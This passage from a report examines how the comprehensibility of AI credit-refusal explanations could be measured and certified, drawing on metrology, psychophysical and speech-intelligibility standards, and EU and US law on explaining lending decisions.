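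For tests with people, the equivalent would be a reference letter. Suppose several thousand readers from the specified population took the test with one standard letter, and 60% passed. A laboratory could include that letter in every later test. If only 50% of its own panel passed, its readers, wording or conditions must differ from the original ones, and its results for the bank's letters would be doubtful. The laboratory might not be able to correct those results by simply adding ten percentage points, since a panel that does badly on one letter may not do equally badly on the next.

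A chain of calibrations also has to end at a reference. For software this could be the institute's reference results, but for understanding it would be an agreed letter, test and population. Unlike the constant that defines the kilogram, the population can change. If people learn more about credit models over ten years, the same letter will get a higher pass rate. The laboratories would therefore have to retest the reference letter periodically and publish the new value.

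Zeuner and Couvreur, of the Swiss metrology institute, note that "traceability" in AI usually refers to tracing cause and effect inside a system to prevent bias or drift. Adel and colleagues write that explainable AI supports metrological traceability and aims to provide reference standards that make predictions understandable. That stretches the term, because an explanation has no agreed value against which anything can be compared. A buyer offered "traceable explanations" should ask whether they are backed by a chain of calibrations or only by a log file.

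### How uncertain a test result is

According to JCGM, a measurement only allows people to assign a range of reasonable values to the measurand, so metrologists don't expect to find a single true value. Adel and colleagues say results should include this range, because "a measurement reported without an associated uncertainty is incomplete".

The mean accuracy in Baer and colleagues' group with fully faithful explanations was 0.690, with a standard deviation of 0.237 among 51 people. The standard error, which is the uncertainty of the mean from sampling alone, is

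u = 0.237 / √51 ≈ 0.033

Metrologists usually multiply this by a coverage factor, which IAS (2022), a glossary from a US accreditation body, defines in the vocabulary's terms as the number that turns a combined standard uncertainty into an expanded one. A factor of 2 gives an interval that covers the value with a probability of about 95%:

U = 2 × 0.033 ≈ 0.066

The result is 0.69 ± 0.066, or roughly 0.62 to 0.76. Guessing gives 0.50, so at the lower end the explanation did little for the average reader, and at the upper end it helped a fair amount. To reach ± 0.02, the researchers would have needed (2 × 0.237 / 0.02)² people, or about 560.

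Asking each participant more questions would barely improve the estimate. If each participant has a fixed chance of getting any question right, even an unlimited number of questions would only reduce the standard deviation from 0.237 to about 0.22, which gives ± 0.061 with 51 participants. Most of the spread comes from real differences between participants, so a better estimate requires more participants.

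The interval of ± 0.066 also leaves out everything that didn't vary in the experiment. The GUM distinguishes Type A components of uncertainty, which people evaluate with statistics, from Type B components, which they evaluate in other ways. Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling of Measuring Systems*, associate Type B with systematic influences such as the equipment and the surroundings. For a comprehension test these would include:

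- which people the laboratory recruited, and through which panel
- which 20 questions it used, and how it worded them
- how much practice and feedback people had
- how long they had, and whether they took the test at home or in a laboratory
- how the researchers scored any written answers
- which decisions they picked for people to explain or predict

Nobody has published values for most of these. To see how much they could matter, suppose that recruiting from another panel contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.05, and that using different questions contributes 0.03. Independent components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

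| Component | With 51 people | With 560 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of readers (from the experiment) | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Recruitment (invented) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Questions and wording (invented) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| Expanded uncertainty, coverage factor 2 | ± 0.13 | ± 0.12 |

On these figures, testing eleven times as many people would barely improve the result. The money would be better spent on a second panel and a second set of questions, which would also show whether the invented values are roughly right.

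Measuring comprehensibility as the share of readers who reach a given score provides the more convincing scale but requires larger samples. In the same group, 23 of 51 people (45%) got at least 16 answers right, with a sampling uncertainty of ± 14 percentage points. Reducing the uncertainty to ± 5 points would take about 400 people, and reducing it to ± 2 points would take about 2,500.

A deletion test on a single loan file has no sampling error if the replacement values are fixed. Its remaining uncertainty depends on what the result is claimed to measure. In the invented loan case, AOPC was 0.354 with average values as replacements and 0.254 with zeros. If the specification calls for averages, the result is 0.354. But if a vendor presents the number as the explanation's faithfulness without naming a replacement, the choice of replacement adds uncertainty. Treating every value between the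 two as equally likely gives a standard uncertainty of 0.05/√3, or 0.029, and a result of 0.30 ± 0.06. Other replacements could give values outside that range, so even this uncertainty may be too small.

Some researchers do state an uncertainty. Mayne and colleagues, for example, gave confidence intervals for the rates of highly misleading explanations. These intervals don't account for the choice of readers, who were all language models, and a rate measured with loan applicants as the readers might well fall outside them.

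### Whether laboratories agree

When two national measurement institutes weigh the same object, they check whether the difference between their results is smaller than their combined uncertainty. A comprehension test could use the same check. Suppose one laboratory reports a comprehension score of 0.69 ± 0.066 for a letter and another reports 0.58 ± 0.07 for the same letter. The difference is 0.11 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.066² + 0.07²), or 0.096, so the results are incompatible. If both laboratories had included the uncertainty from recruitment and wording, and each had arrived at ± 0.13, the combined uncertainty would be 0.18 and the results would be compatible.

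In chemistry, many results for the same measurand seem to conflict. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* suggests this may be because analysts leave out a component of the uncertainty and so state uncertainties that are too small. Compatible results with wide uncertainties are not much use to a certifier, but they are better than two narrow intervals that don't overlap, at least one of which is wrong.

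Laboratories could compare their software for explanation metrics almost immediately, since they can all download the same model and data. To compare tests of understanding, they would have to share the letters, questions and recruitment rules, and each run the test on its own panel. The existing user studies can't replace such a comparison, because their tasks, readers and training differed too much.

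### What metrology institutes are doing

Metrology institutes have begun to take an interest in AI, and explainability appears in their plans, usually as one item among several. EURAMET, the European association of metrology institutes, included the topic *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* in its 2025 funding call. One of the topic's five objectives was to develop "quantitative metrics for assessment of explainability, accuracy and robustness". According to the call text, a lack of generally accepted metrics for AI performance and data quality was holding up technical standards on AI testing. The call offered up to €2.6 million for a project of up to three years.

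EURAMET did not fund a project on this topic. *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation*, which lists the outcomes for all parts of the call, marks the topic "Not Funded". The list has a separate label, "No bid", for topics that attracted no proposals, so at least one team presumably applied. Half of the 18 topics in the same part of the call received funding, including optical clocks and gravity measurement.

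The Swedish institute RISE is preparing another attempt. It received SEK 245,000 to prepare a bid to EURAMET between May and September 2026, according to Vinnova's *Metrologically based methods and tools* (2026). The team wants to use item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's, to measure both the abilities of AI models and the difficulty of their tasks. The project is about AI performance, but the same mathematics would apply to the abilities of readers and the difficulty of questions about a letter. EURAMET's *Building Trustworthy AI for European Science* announced an online workshop on commonly agreed metrics for September or October 2026. The workshop's results are to inform a call for research in 2027.

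In Germany, PTB has combined its AI work in a competence centre called KI-Met. Metrology News' *Metrology Standards Institute Creates Competence Center AI and Metrology* mentions a framework for judging the quality of medical data and an extension of TraCIM to AI applications. PTB's vice-president thinks these building blocks could make PTB the first metrology institute to certify AI algorithms. None of these examples is a test of explanations, though PTB's researchers have done much of the work on planted data and suppressor variables.

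NPL has the largest new programme, the Centre for AI Measurement. UKTN's *National Physical Laboratory to establish £10m AI measurement centre* (2026) puts its public funding at £10.5 million, and the contract notice on Find a Tender gives an estimated term of April 2026 to March 2030. The centre set its official launch for 10 November 2026. Its aims, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, include methods for defining what is being measured and for quantifying uncertainty, the two requirements that explanation metrics most often neglect. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, explains that a call for evidence, open until 9 October, would help decide which testing problems the centre takes on first.

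France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) has concentrated on evaluating and certifying AI systems. At a 2024 workshop for directors of metrology institutes, Agnès Delaborde of LNE spoke about bias, uncertainty and the importance of certifying AI models, according to BIPM's *NMI Directors' Workshop Highlights AI as a Key Topic for Metrology*. In the US, NIST has done more than the other institutes to define the terms used to discuss explanations, in its four principles and its framework for managing AI risks. Neither document provides a reference explanation or a calibrated test.

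The Swiss institute is developing a conformity test that treats transparency as one of five "assets" to protect over an AI application's life. Zeuner and Couvreur acknowledge that some of these properties are not technical, and they let manufacturers specify their own interpretation. This lets the scheme work for many kinds of product, but two products could then pass the transparency test even if the quantity measured was different for each, and a buyer could not compare them.

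Most institutes may also be unable to run tests of understanding on their own. Adel and colleagues class explainability and interpretability as socio-technical characteristics, meaning that they involve people as well as algorithms. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* says most institutes are unlikely to have socio-technical expertise in house and advises them to find partners. An institute could publish reference data, check a laboratory's software and review its list of uncertainties, but it would probably need to work with specialists in reading tests to establish the pass rate of a reference letter.

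## How loudness, speech intelligibility and reading difficulty were standardised

Some quantities on labels and certificates already depend on how people perceive or understand things. The lumens on a lamp's box measure light as people see it, noise limits account for how people hear, and a voice alarm may have to pass a test of whether listeners can make out its words. The committees that developed these measures had to deal with differences between people, as would anyone testing how well people understand refusal letters.

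### Brightness and loudness

The eye is much more sensitive to green light than to deep red. In 1924 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted an average of several experiments in which people had compared lights of different colours. The result is the luminous efficiency function, V(λ), which gives the eye's sensitivity at each wavelength λ as a fraction of its peak at 555 nanometres. An instrument can then replace the people:

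luminous flux in lumens = 683 × sum over all wavelengths of (power in watts × V(λ))

One watt of light at 555 nanometres gives 683 lumens. At 650 nanometres, a deep red, V is 0.107, so one watt gives about 73 lumens. The factor of 683 also defines the candela, the SI base unit of luminous intensity.

The average doesn't fit everyone. People without red-sensitive cells in their eyes see a red lamp as much dimmer than its lumens indicate, and older people's eyes let less blue light through. In near-darkness, everyone's peak sensitivity shifts towards blue-green, which requires a separate function. The 1924 values are also too low for blue light. Researchers have published corrections, but ordinary photometry still uses the original function, presumably because it is more useful for everyone to share one function than to correct a small error.

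For loudness, researchers asked people to adjust a tone until it sounded as loud as a reference tone of 1,000 hertz. In the current contours, a 100-hertz tone needs about 64 decibels to sound as loud as the reference at 40 decibels, so both have a loudness level of 40 phons. Phons don't show how many times louder one sound is than another. The sone, which Stevens proposed in 1936, uses people's judgments of when a sound is twice as loud, which on average takes about 10 phons:

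loudness in sones = 2^((phons − 40)/10)

The formula applies above about 40 phons. A 60-phon sound has a loudness of 4 sones, four times that of a 40-phon sound. Michell's objection applies here too, because the fact that people call one sound "twice as loud" as another doesn't prove that loudness is a quantity.

The contours describe people aged 18 to 25 with normal hearing. When the international standards body ISO revised them in 2003, some low-frequency values moved by about 15 decibels. Most noise limits still use "A-weighted" decibels, which are corrected using measurements from the 1930s.

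### Odour panels

No instrument can yet replace the human nose for measuring the mixed smells from a farm or a sewage works, so the European standard EN 13725 still relies on a panel of people. A laboratory dilutes a sample with odourless air until only half of the panel can detect it. If that takes a 500-fold dilution, the sample has 500 odour units per cubic metre.

Before joining the panel, candidates repeatedly sniff n-butanol, a common solvent. Their average detection threshold has to be between 20 and 80 parts per billion, and their results have to be consistent. The laboratory rejects people with an unusually keen sense of smell as well as those with a poor one, and keeps checking the people it accepts. The odour unit is also based on n-butanol. One unit has the same effect on a panel as 123 micrograms of n-butanol in a cubic metre of air. Laboratories in different countries can all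 buy n-butanol, so they can use it to compare their panels.

A laboratory that tests refusal letters could copy this method and admit only readers who score within a set range on a reference letter. This would make its results more repeatable, but it would exclude the people who find such letters hardest and most need them to be clear. Unlike differences between noses in an odour test, differences between readers are part of the result in a comprehension test, so the laboratory would do better to use the reference letter to check the whole panel than to select its members.

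### Predicting whether listeners can make out the words

The closest precedent for an explanation metric is the speech transmission index (STI), which runs from 0 to 1. IEC's *Sound system equipment* (2003) defines it as a physical quantity that represents how well a room or sound system transmits speech "with respect to intelligibility". Steeneken, who developed the index with Tammo Houtgast, writes in *The measurement of speech intelligibility* (2001) that such methods predict intelligibility from physical properties rather than measure it, which makes the STI an indicator.

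The method relies on the way speech rises and falls in intensity, most strongly about three times a second, as one syllable follows another. Echoes fill the gaps between syllables and background noise covers them, so the fluctuations that reach the listener are shallower. A tester measures the loss as follows:

1. Play noise with the frequency range of speech through the system, making its intensity rise and fall at a known rate.
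2. Measure the depth of the fluctuation where a listener would be, and divide it by the original depth to get m.
3. Convert m to an apparent signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = 10 log₁₀(m/(1 − m)), and count anything beyond ±15 decibels as ±15.
4. Rescale the result to between 0 and 1 with (SNR + 15)/30.
5. Do this for 14 rates of fluctuation in each of seven frequency bands, which gives 98 values. Average them within each band and combine the bands, giving more weight to those that matter most for speech.

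| Share of the fluctuation that remains (m) | Apparent signal-to-noise ratio | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 decibels | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 decibels | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −6 decibels | 0.30 |

The full calculation also corrects for effects in the ear, such as one frequency band masking the next. According to the IEC, repeated measurements in steady noise typically have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The full method takes around ten minutes, while STIPA, a shorter version for public-address systems, takes less than half a minute.

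### How researchers checked the index against listeners

Steeneken and Houtgast had listeners write down nonsense words they heard through many channels with various kinds of noise, echo and distortion. They then set the weights and limits in the formula so that the index matched the listeners' scores. Researchers later tested a revised version on 68 new conditions, which was a stronger check than matching the channels used to set the formula. The revised version predicted word scores to within 4 to 6%, according to *Validation of the revised STI-r method*.

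In an earlier comparison, eleven laboratories in different countries tested the same 16 conditions with listeners, each using its own words and scoring. Steeneken's *Forty years of speech intelligibility assessment (and some history)* (2014) reports the rank correlations. The correlation between the English and Dutch tests was only 0.40, partly because the Dutch one scored only consonants. RASTI, an early short version of the STI, had a correlation of 0.83 with the English test and 0.82 with the Dutch one. For all eleven laboratories, RASTI agreed with the listeners' scores better than the other laboratories' tests did on average.

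This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation metric. But listeners in the STI tests only had to recognise words, which is easier to measure than comprehension. Researchers even used nonsense words so that listeners could not guess from the meaning. A loudspeaker that perfectly transmits "the geospatial covariate dominated the risk posterior" has an excellent STI, although most loan applicants would not understand the sentence.

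### Minimum values for alarms

IEC's *Sound system equipment* (2020), the current edition, lists people who certify voice alarms among its users but sets no pass marks for the alarms. Other standards set those marks, and independent bodies issue the certificates. Steeneken gives recommended minimum scores, from 0.45 for alerts and warnings to above 0.60 for relaxed conversation.

BSI's *Draft BS 5839-8* (2021), a consultation draft for the British standard on voice alarms, recommends an average of at least 0.50 over all measuring points, with at least 90% of the points at 0.45 or higher. A hall of 1,000 square metres needs at least ten points, spread evenly and chosen without regard to the loudspeakers. If eight points measure 0.56 and two measure 0.44, the average is high enough at 0.536, but the hall fails because only 80% of the points reach 0.45. A standard for refusal letters could set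 two similar requirements, so that very good results from some readers could not offset very poor results from others.

Such details matter because a contractor's pay can depend on passing an audit, as Barnett notes in *BS 7443 Sound Systems for Emergency Purposes and Speech Intelligibility*. The older standard he discusses required an STI of 0.5 without specifying where or when, which, taken literally, meant everywhere and always. SFPE's *Audibility vs. Intelligibility of Fire Alarm Systems* describes a US fire code that requires intelligibility but puts its guidance on measuring it in an unenforceable annex. A law that requires "understandable" AI decisions without an agreed test would have the same weakness.

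Even an established proxy can conflict with a test on people. *Word score vs. STI tests of a public address system*, by Fong, Hanrahan-Tan and Leembruggen, describes a new underground station in Sydney that had to reach a speech transmission index (STI) of 0.5 but averaged 0.46 at ten points on its platform. The client suggested testing listeners instead. Six people listened at 47 positions and wrote down 85% of the words correctly. A graph in the Australian standard converts 85% to an STI of 0.57, so the platform passed.

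The platform probably passed largely because of the conversion graph. Fong and colleagues point out that the graph derives from experiments with meaningless Dutch words played over headphones. Real English words are easier to recognise, and people on a platform can use both ears to separate speech from echoes. The platform's results were closer to those of an earlier study with English words. If that study gives the right conversion, 85% corresponds to an STI near the measured values, and the platform fails both tests. Similarly, a bank that failed a computed metric could be tempted to look for a more lenient human test, so a standard should specify in advance which result counts.

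### Listeners the index does not fit

According to Steeneken, listening to a foreign language has roughly the same effect as lowering the signal-to-noise ratio by 4 decibels. The STI scale covers 30 decibels, so this is a drop of about 0.13, and a station with an STI of 0.50 may serve a foreign visitor about as well as one with 0.37 serves a native listener. In the 2020 edition, IEC includes adjusted tables for non-native listeners and for people over 60 with hearing loss, and warns that the index can fail with some kinds of sound, such as digitally compressed speech.

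The index is also based on a particular kind of voice. Morales, Leembruggen and colleagues found published evidence that the average spectrum of men's speech differed substantially from the one IEC recommended, and measured 40 British men to investigate. The 2020 edition of the standard greatly reduced the two lowest frequency bands of its male test signal and dropped the separate spectrum and weights for female speech.

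### Readers and texts on one scale

The Lexile scale, from the US company MetaMetrics, measures texts and readers in the same unit. A reader's measure comes from a reading test, and a text's comes from a formula that uses sentence length and how common the words are. Together, these two features predicted how hard people found test passages. Two kinds of text fix the unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the degree Celsius. Basic first-grade reading books are at 200 and an encyclopedia is at 1,200.

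A version of the Rasch model links the two measures:

expected share of right answers = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), with x = 1.1 + (reader − text)/225

The constant 1.1 sets the expected share of correct answers to questions about a text at 75% when the reader's measure equals the text's. Suppose a bank's refusal letter measures 1,200 and an applicant measures 900. Then x is 1.1 − 300/225, or about −0.23, and the applicant should get about 44% of the questions right. If the bank rewrote the letter to measure 900, the expected share would rise to 75%.

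Unlike most explanation metrics, this gives a different answer for each reader. But the text's measure depends only on the surface of the writing, and so do older readability formulas such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"We refused your loan because your debts exceed half of your yearly income" has 13 words and 18 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 5.8. "We refused your loan. Your debts exceed half of your yearly income" gets about 2.5. The second version seems three school years easier, but it leaves out that the debts were the reason. Reversing the word order of either version would not change its grade, nor would replacing "debts" with "rents", which would make the explanation false.

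Such formulas also ignore what readers already know. For example, "lien" is a short word, but many borrowers have never seen it. The scores can still help find letters with many long sentences, but a bank that edits its letters to improve the score may cut the connecting words that make an explanation intelligible. For older pupils, the US Common Core school standards recommend choosing books by qualitative methods rather than by these scores.

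### People as measuring instruments

Some metrologists want to treat people as instruments in a stricter sense. In *Metrology of human-based measurements*, Pendrill and Petersson (2015) argue that the person should count as the instrument and the task as the object. They are replying to Mark Wilson and colleagues, whom they quote as saying that measurement standards in the social sciences would be "of not much practicable use" even in the best case. Wilson's team regarded the questionnaire as the instrument, so a standard would have to include the particular people who answered it.

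The Rasch model separates a person's ability from a task's difficulty, so a task that a large and representative group has attempted can serve as a reference for new tasks. Pendrill and Petersson imagine a certified reference for the difficulty of a physics concept.

Pendrill and Fisher (2026), in *Uniting Psychometric Modelling and Poisson Distributions*, work through a very simple case in which members of the Munduruku people of Brazil judged how many dots were in a cloud. They set a cloud's difficulty equal to the natural logarithm of its number of dots, so it can be predicted from theory before anyone tries the task. Eight dots have a difficulty of 2.08 and two dots have a difficulty of 0.69, so a person with a 50% chance of counting eight correctly should have an 80% chance with two.

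They call the human counter a prototype for similar tasks by AI agents. Neither paper deals with explanations of AI decisions, so applying the idea to a refusal letter is a large extrapolation. Nobody can calculate a letter's difficulty from theory. A large trial could estimate it, but only for readers who find the same questions hard. *Thurstone-type Thresholds* describes three stages in the development of measures in the human sciences. At first a quantity is inseparable from a single test, later several tests share a scale, and finally a theory specifies the quantity. Tests of explanations are still at the first stage.

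### Whether AI decisions meet the same conditions

The cases suggest that a human response can be standardised only if it is stable, people agree on a task, any proxy predicts the response, and some organisation maintains the reference. No standard lists these four conditions, and the comparison with AI decisions is an inference from the cases.

Stability is the hardest condition to meet, because readers' knowledge of credit decisions can change from year to year, while the eye's response to green light stays much the same. An average is also less useful when readers fall into separate groups, as Baer and colleagues' participants did. A narrow population, such as first-time borrowers in one country, might still be stable enough for a few years.

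Agreeing on a task is more achievable, although researchers still use at least five. The people who matched tones all did the same task, as did those who sniffed butanol, although neither task covers everything about hearing or smell. A committee could choose forward simulation with altered applications for refusal letters and a different task for loan officers. It would have to justify each choice by what the reader needs to do.

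No computed metric meets the condition for a proxy yet. To match the STI, a metric's developers would have to fit it to readers' results on many explanations and then use it to predict the results on new ones within a stated error. The odour standard shows that certification can start without a proxy, with people doing every test. That would cost more, and a bank with hundreds of letter templates could probably test only a sample.

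Standards need continuing maintenance. According to IEC, the STI standard is in its fifth edition, was corrected in 2025 and has a stability date of 2028. In *New metrological horizons*, Fisher (2008) urged metrology organisations to provide calibration and traceability for measures of "human, social, and natural capital", but no organisation maintains an equivalent reference for explanations.

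## What laws and technical standards require

European and US laws require banks to explain certain AI decisions, but they describe the required explanation with words such as "comprehensible", "meaningful" and "specific" instead of setting a minimum score. They also name different readers, so an explanation that satisfies one provision may not satisfy another.

### Three readers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys its credit model from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

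The current wording of Article 13 (European Commission, *Article 13*) requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and "comprehensible to deployers". The requirements to be concise and to be complete conflict, just as measures of size conflict with the Degree of Explainability.

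The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For explanations, the provider only has to describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A vendor could meet that requirement by writing that its model comes with SHAP values, without giving a faithfulness score or any evidence that loan officers can understand them. The vendor would still have to ensure that the bank can interpret the output, but the article doesn't specify how to check this.

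Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system must enable the people who oversee it, such as loan officers, to understand its capacities and limits and "to correctly interpret" its output, "as appropriate and proportionate". It must also enable them to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, and to override the output when necessary. The word "correctly" is useful to a tester because it implies that some interpretations are wrong. But the experiments with apartment prices showed that someone who interprets a model well may still fail to override it, so a test for Article 14 would have to cover both abilities.

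The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a refused applicant would ask the bank, although the vendor may be the only one who knows how the model works.

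The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. A piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect, because data protection law contains an equivalent right. But that older right covers only decisions made entirely by a machine, while Article 86 also covers a refusal that a loan officer signs after looking at a credit score, which is probably how many banks work. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, sets the practical criterion that explanations must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

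### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment's preamble gives the late arrival of technical standards as one of the main reasons for the delay.

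Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to the preamble, if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model need no additional certification as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change ends the exemption. A bank that retrains its credit model every few months would therefore need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

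It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The list of postponed provisions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not include it, so the general date of 2 August 2026 should apply. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. An applicant refused credit today could argue that the right already exists, and the bank could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention Article 86.

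### The role of metrology authorities

The Act does mention metrology authorities, but in Article 15, which is about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission must work with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities" to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics".

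The last phrase could cover comprehensibility only if explaining decisions were part of a system's intended purpose, because the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve that purpose. That might be true of a tool that writes refusal letters, but a credit model's purpose is normally to predict who will default. Articles 13 and 14 don't mention metrology. The Act therefore gives metrology institutes no clear mandate to work on comprehensibility, although they are free to do so.

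### The credit score behind a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires European lenders to explain some decisions. A person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted these words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

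A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, the agency replied that its method was a trade secret. CK received a score and a statement that the agency had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

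In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the information a credit agency had given CK was not enough for her to understand how her credit score had been produced. The agency provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. There were also signs that the information was false, since the score CK received indicated very good credit standing, while the assessment sent to a phone company had led the company to turn her down.

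CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

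The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The agency had to give it in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this test. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

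A bare result is also not enough, because the GDPR gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. The Court reasoned that they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, and CK's score included none. The explanation must at least let a person understand which of their personal data the system used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used".

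The ruling covers both conditions for a comprehensible decision. "Actually applied" requires faithfulness, so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not do, however clearly the lender wrote it. "Intelligible" means that the reader must be able to understand the explanation. The agency seems to have failed on both, since its account to CK was too thin to follow and apparently didn't match the real assessment.

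The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation telling CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual. In the invented loan case, replacing the applicant's late payments with an average record lowered the refusal probability from 0.80 to 0.50. If the bank refused everyone above 0.55, it could write that an average payment record would have led to approval. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the input and running the model again, which is a great advantage over an importance score.

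But several changes might have led to approval, and the judgment doesn't specify which a lender has to mention. A bank could choose the one least likely to provoke a complaint. For example, if the model also relied on the applicant's postcode, a letter about late payments could be true and still omit the fact she would most want to challenge. The requirement to make clear which data the system used should prevent the worst cases, though discovering them would probably require inspecting the model.

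Under the judgment, a company that claims information is a trade secret must hand it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An expert can therefore examine the formula while the applicant gets a readable account. The Court also struck down an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

The Court did not say how to establish that an explanation is intelligible. It described the aim as ensuring that a person "is able fully to understand" the information, which is a high standard if taken literally. If 60% of similar borrowers pass a comprehension test on a bank's letter, that is evidence about the letter, but it doesn't show that the bank has fulfilled its duty to a particular applicant, who might be among the other 40%.

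### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law on credit refusals is older and more concrete. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach the required credit score. Stating only the result is therefore inadequate in the US, as it is in the EU.

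The official interpretation of Regulation B advises lenders that giving more than four reasons for an adverse decision is unlikely to help the applicant. This is one of the few numbers in this area of law. Like the seven items in Miller's memory experiments, it is a limit on length and doesn't show that applicants understand the reasons they are given.

In some respects, the US rules put faithfulness before intelligibility. A lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons based on factors the system actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant may find it puzzling. The interpretation's example is the age of a car, which a lender must disclose even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender also doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may list "length of residence" without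 adding that the period was too short.

An applicant whose notice says only "age of account" has to guess whether the account was too new or too old. Such a notice can comply with Regulation B in the US, but it would probably not satisfy the EU's Court of Justice, because it gives a factor without the principle behind it. A bank that operates in both places could write its letters to meet the stricter European test and use the US list of principal reasons to check that it had left nothing out.

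US bank supervisors have focused more on making models understandable to specialists than to applicants. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of using models. It called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limits and its key assumptions. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people. The guidance set no explainability score, so examiners had to judge whether a bank's documents were good enough.

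### What the technical standards contain

Technical standards could supply the detail that these laws leave out. The standards differ greatly in purpose, and several contain no requirements.

| Document | Status | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | Technical report, 2020 | Surveys methods and names possible measurements |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Technical specification, 2025 | Defines terms and lists methods |
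| ISO/IEC 12792 | International standard | Defines the kinds of information to disclose |
| IEEE 2894 | Guide, 2024 | Defines terms and lists methods |
| IEEE P2976 | Project for a standard | Would set requirements for calling a system explainable |
| EN 18286 | European standard, 2026 | Sets requirements for a provider's quality management |
| prEN 18229 | European draft in three parts | Would set requirements for logging, transparency and human oversight |

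None of these documents is known to set a minimum score for comprehensibility. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a general report on trustworthy AI, comes closest to discussing scores. Sovrano and colleagues quote its advice to consider measuring the quality of explanations by their continuity (stability), consistency and selectivity. These measures are for feature attributions, so they would be of little use for assessing a refusal letter written in ordinary sentences.

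The draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 separates rationales from justifications. The specification matches explanation methods to the objectives of different groups, such as users and policy makers. A bank could use it to choose between a counterfactual explanation and an attribution, but not to show that its applicants understood the result.

ISO/IEC 12792 covers what to disclose. Its abstract in *Information technology*, a listing by the German standards body DIN, describes "a taxonomy of information elements" and their relevance to different people's objectives. If two vendors use the same taxonomy, a buyer can easily see that one of them has left out a section, but can't tell from this whether the sections are clear.

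The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) guide IEEE 2894 sets out an architectural framework for explainable AI. It covers categories of techniques, situations that call for them and ways to evaluate them. As a guide, it offers suggestions and has no mandatory requirements.

The more ambitious P2976 project has the stated scope of defining the requirements an AI method or system must meet to be recognised as explainable, with separate definitions for partially and fully explainable systems. These definitions would be the closest thing in the table to a pass mark. However, a "fully explainable" credit model could still produce letters that most applicants don't understand, so the label would need to state the intended reader.

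### The European drafts

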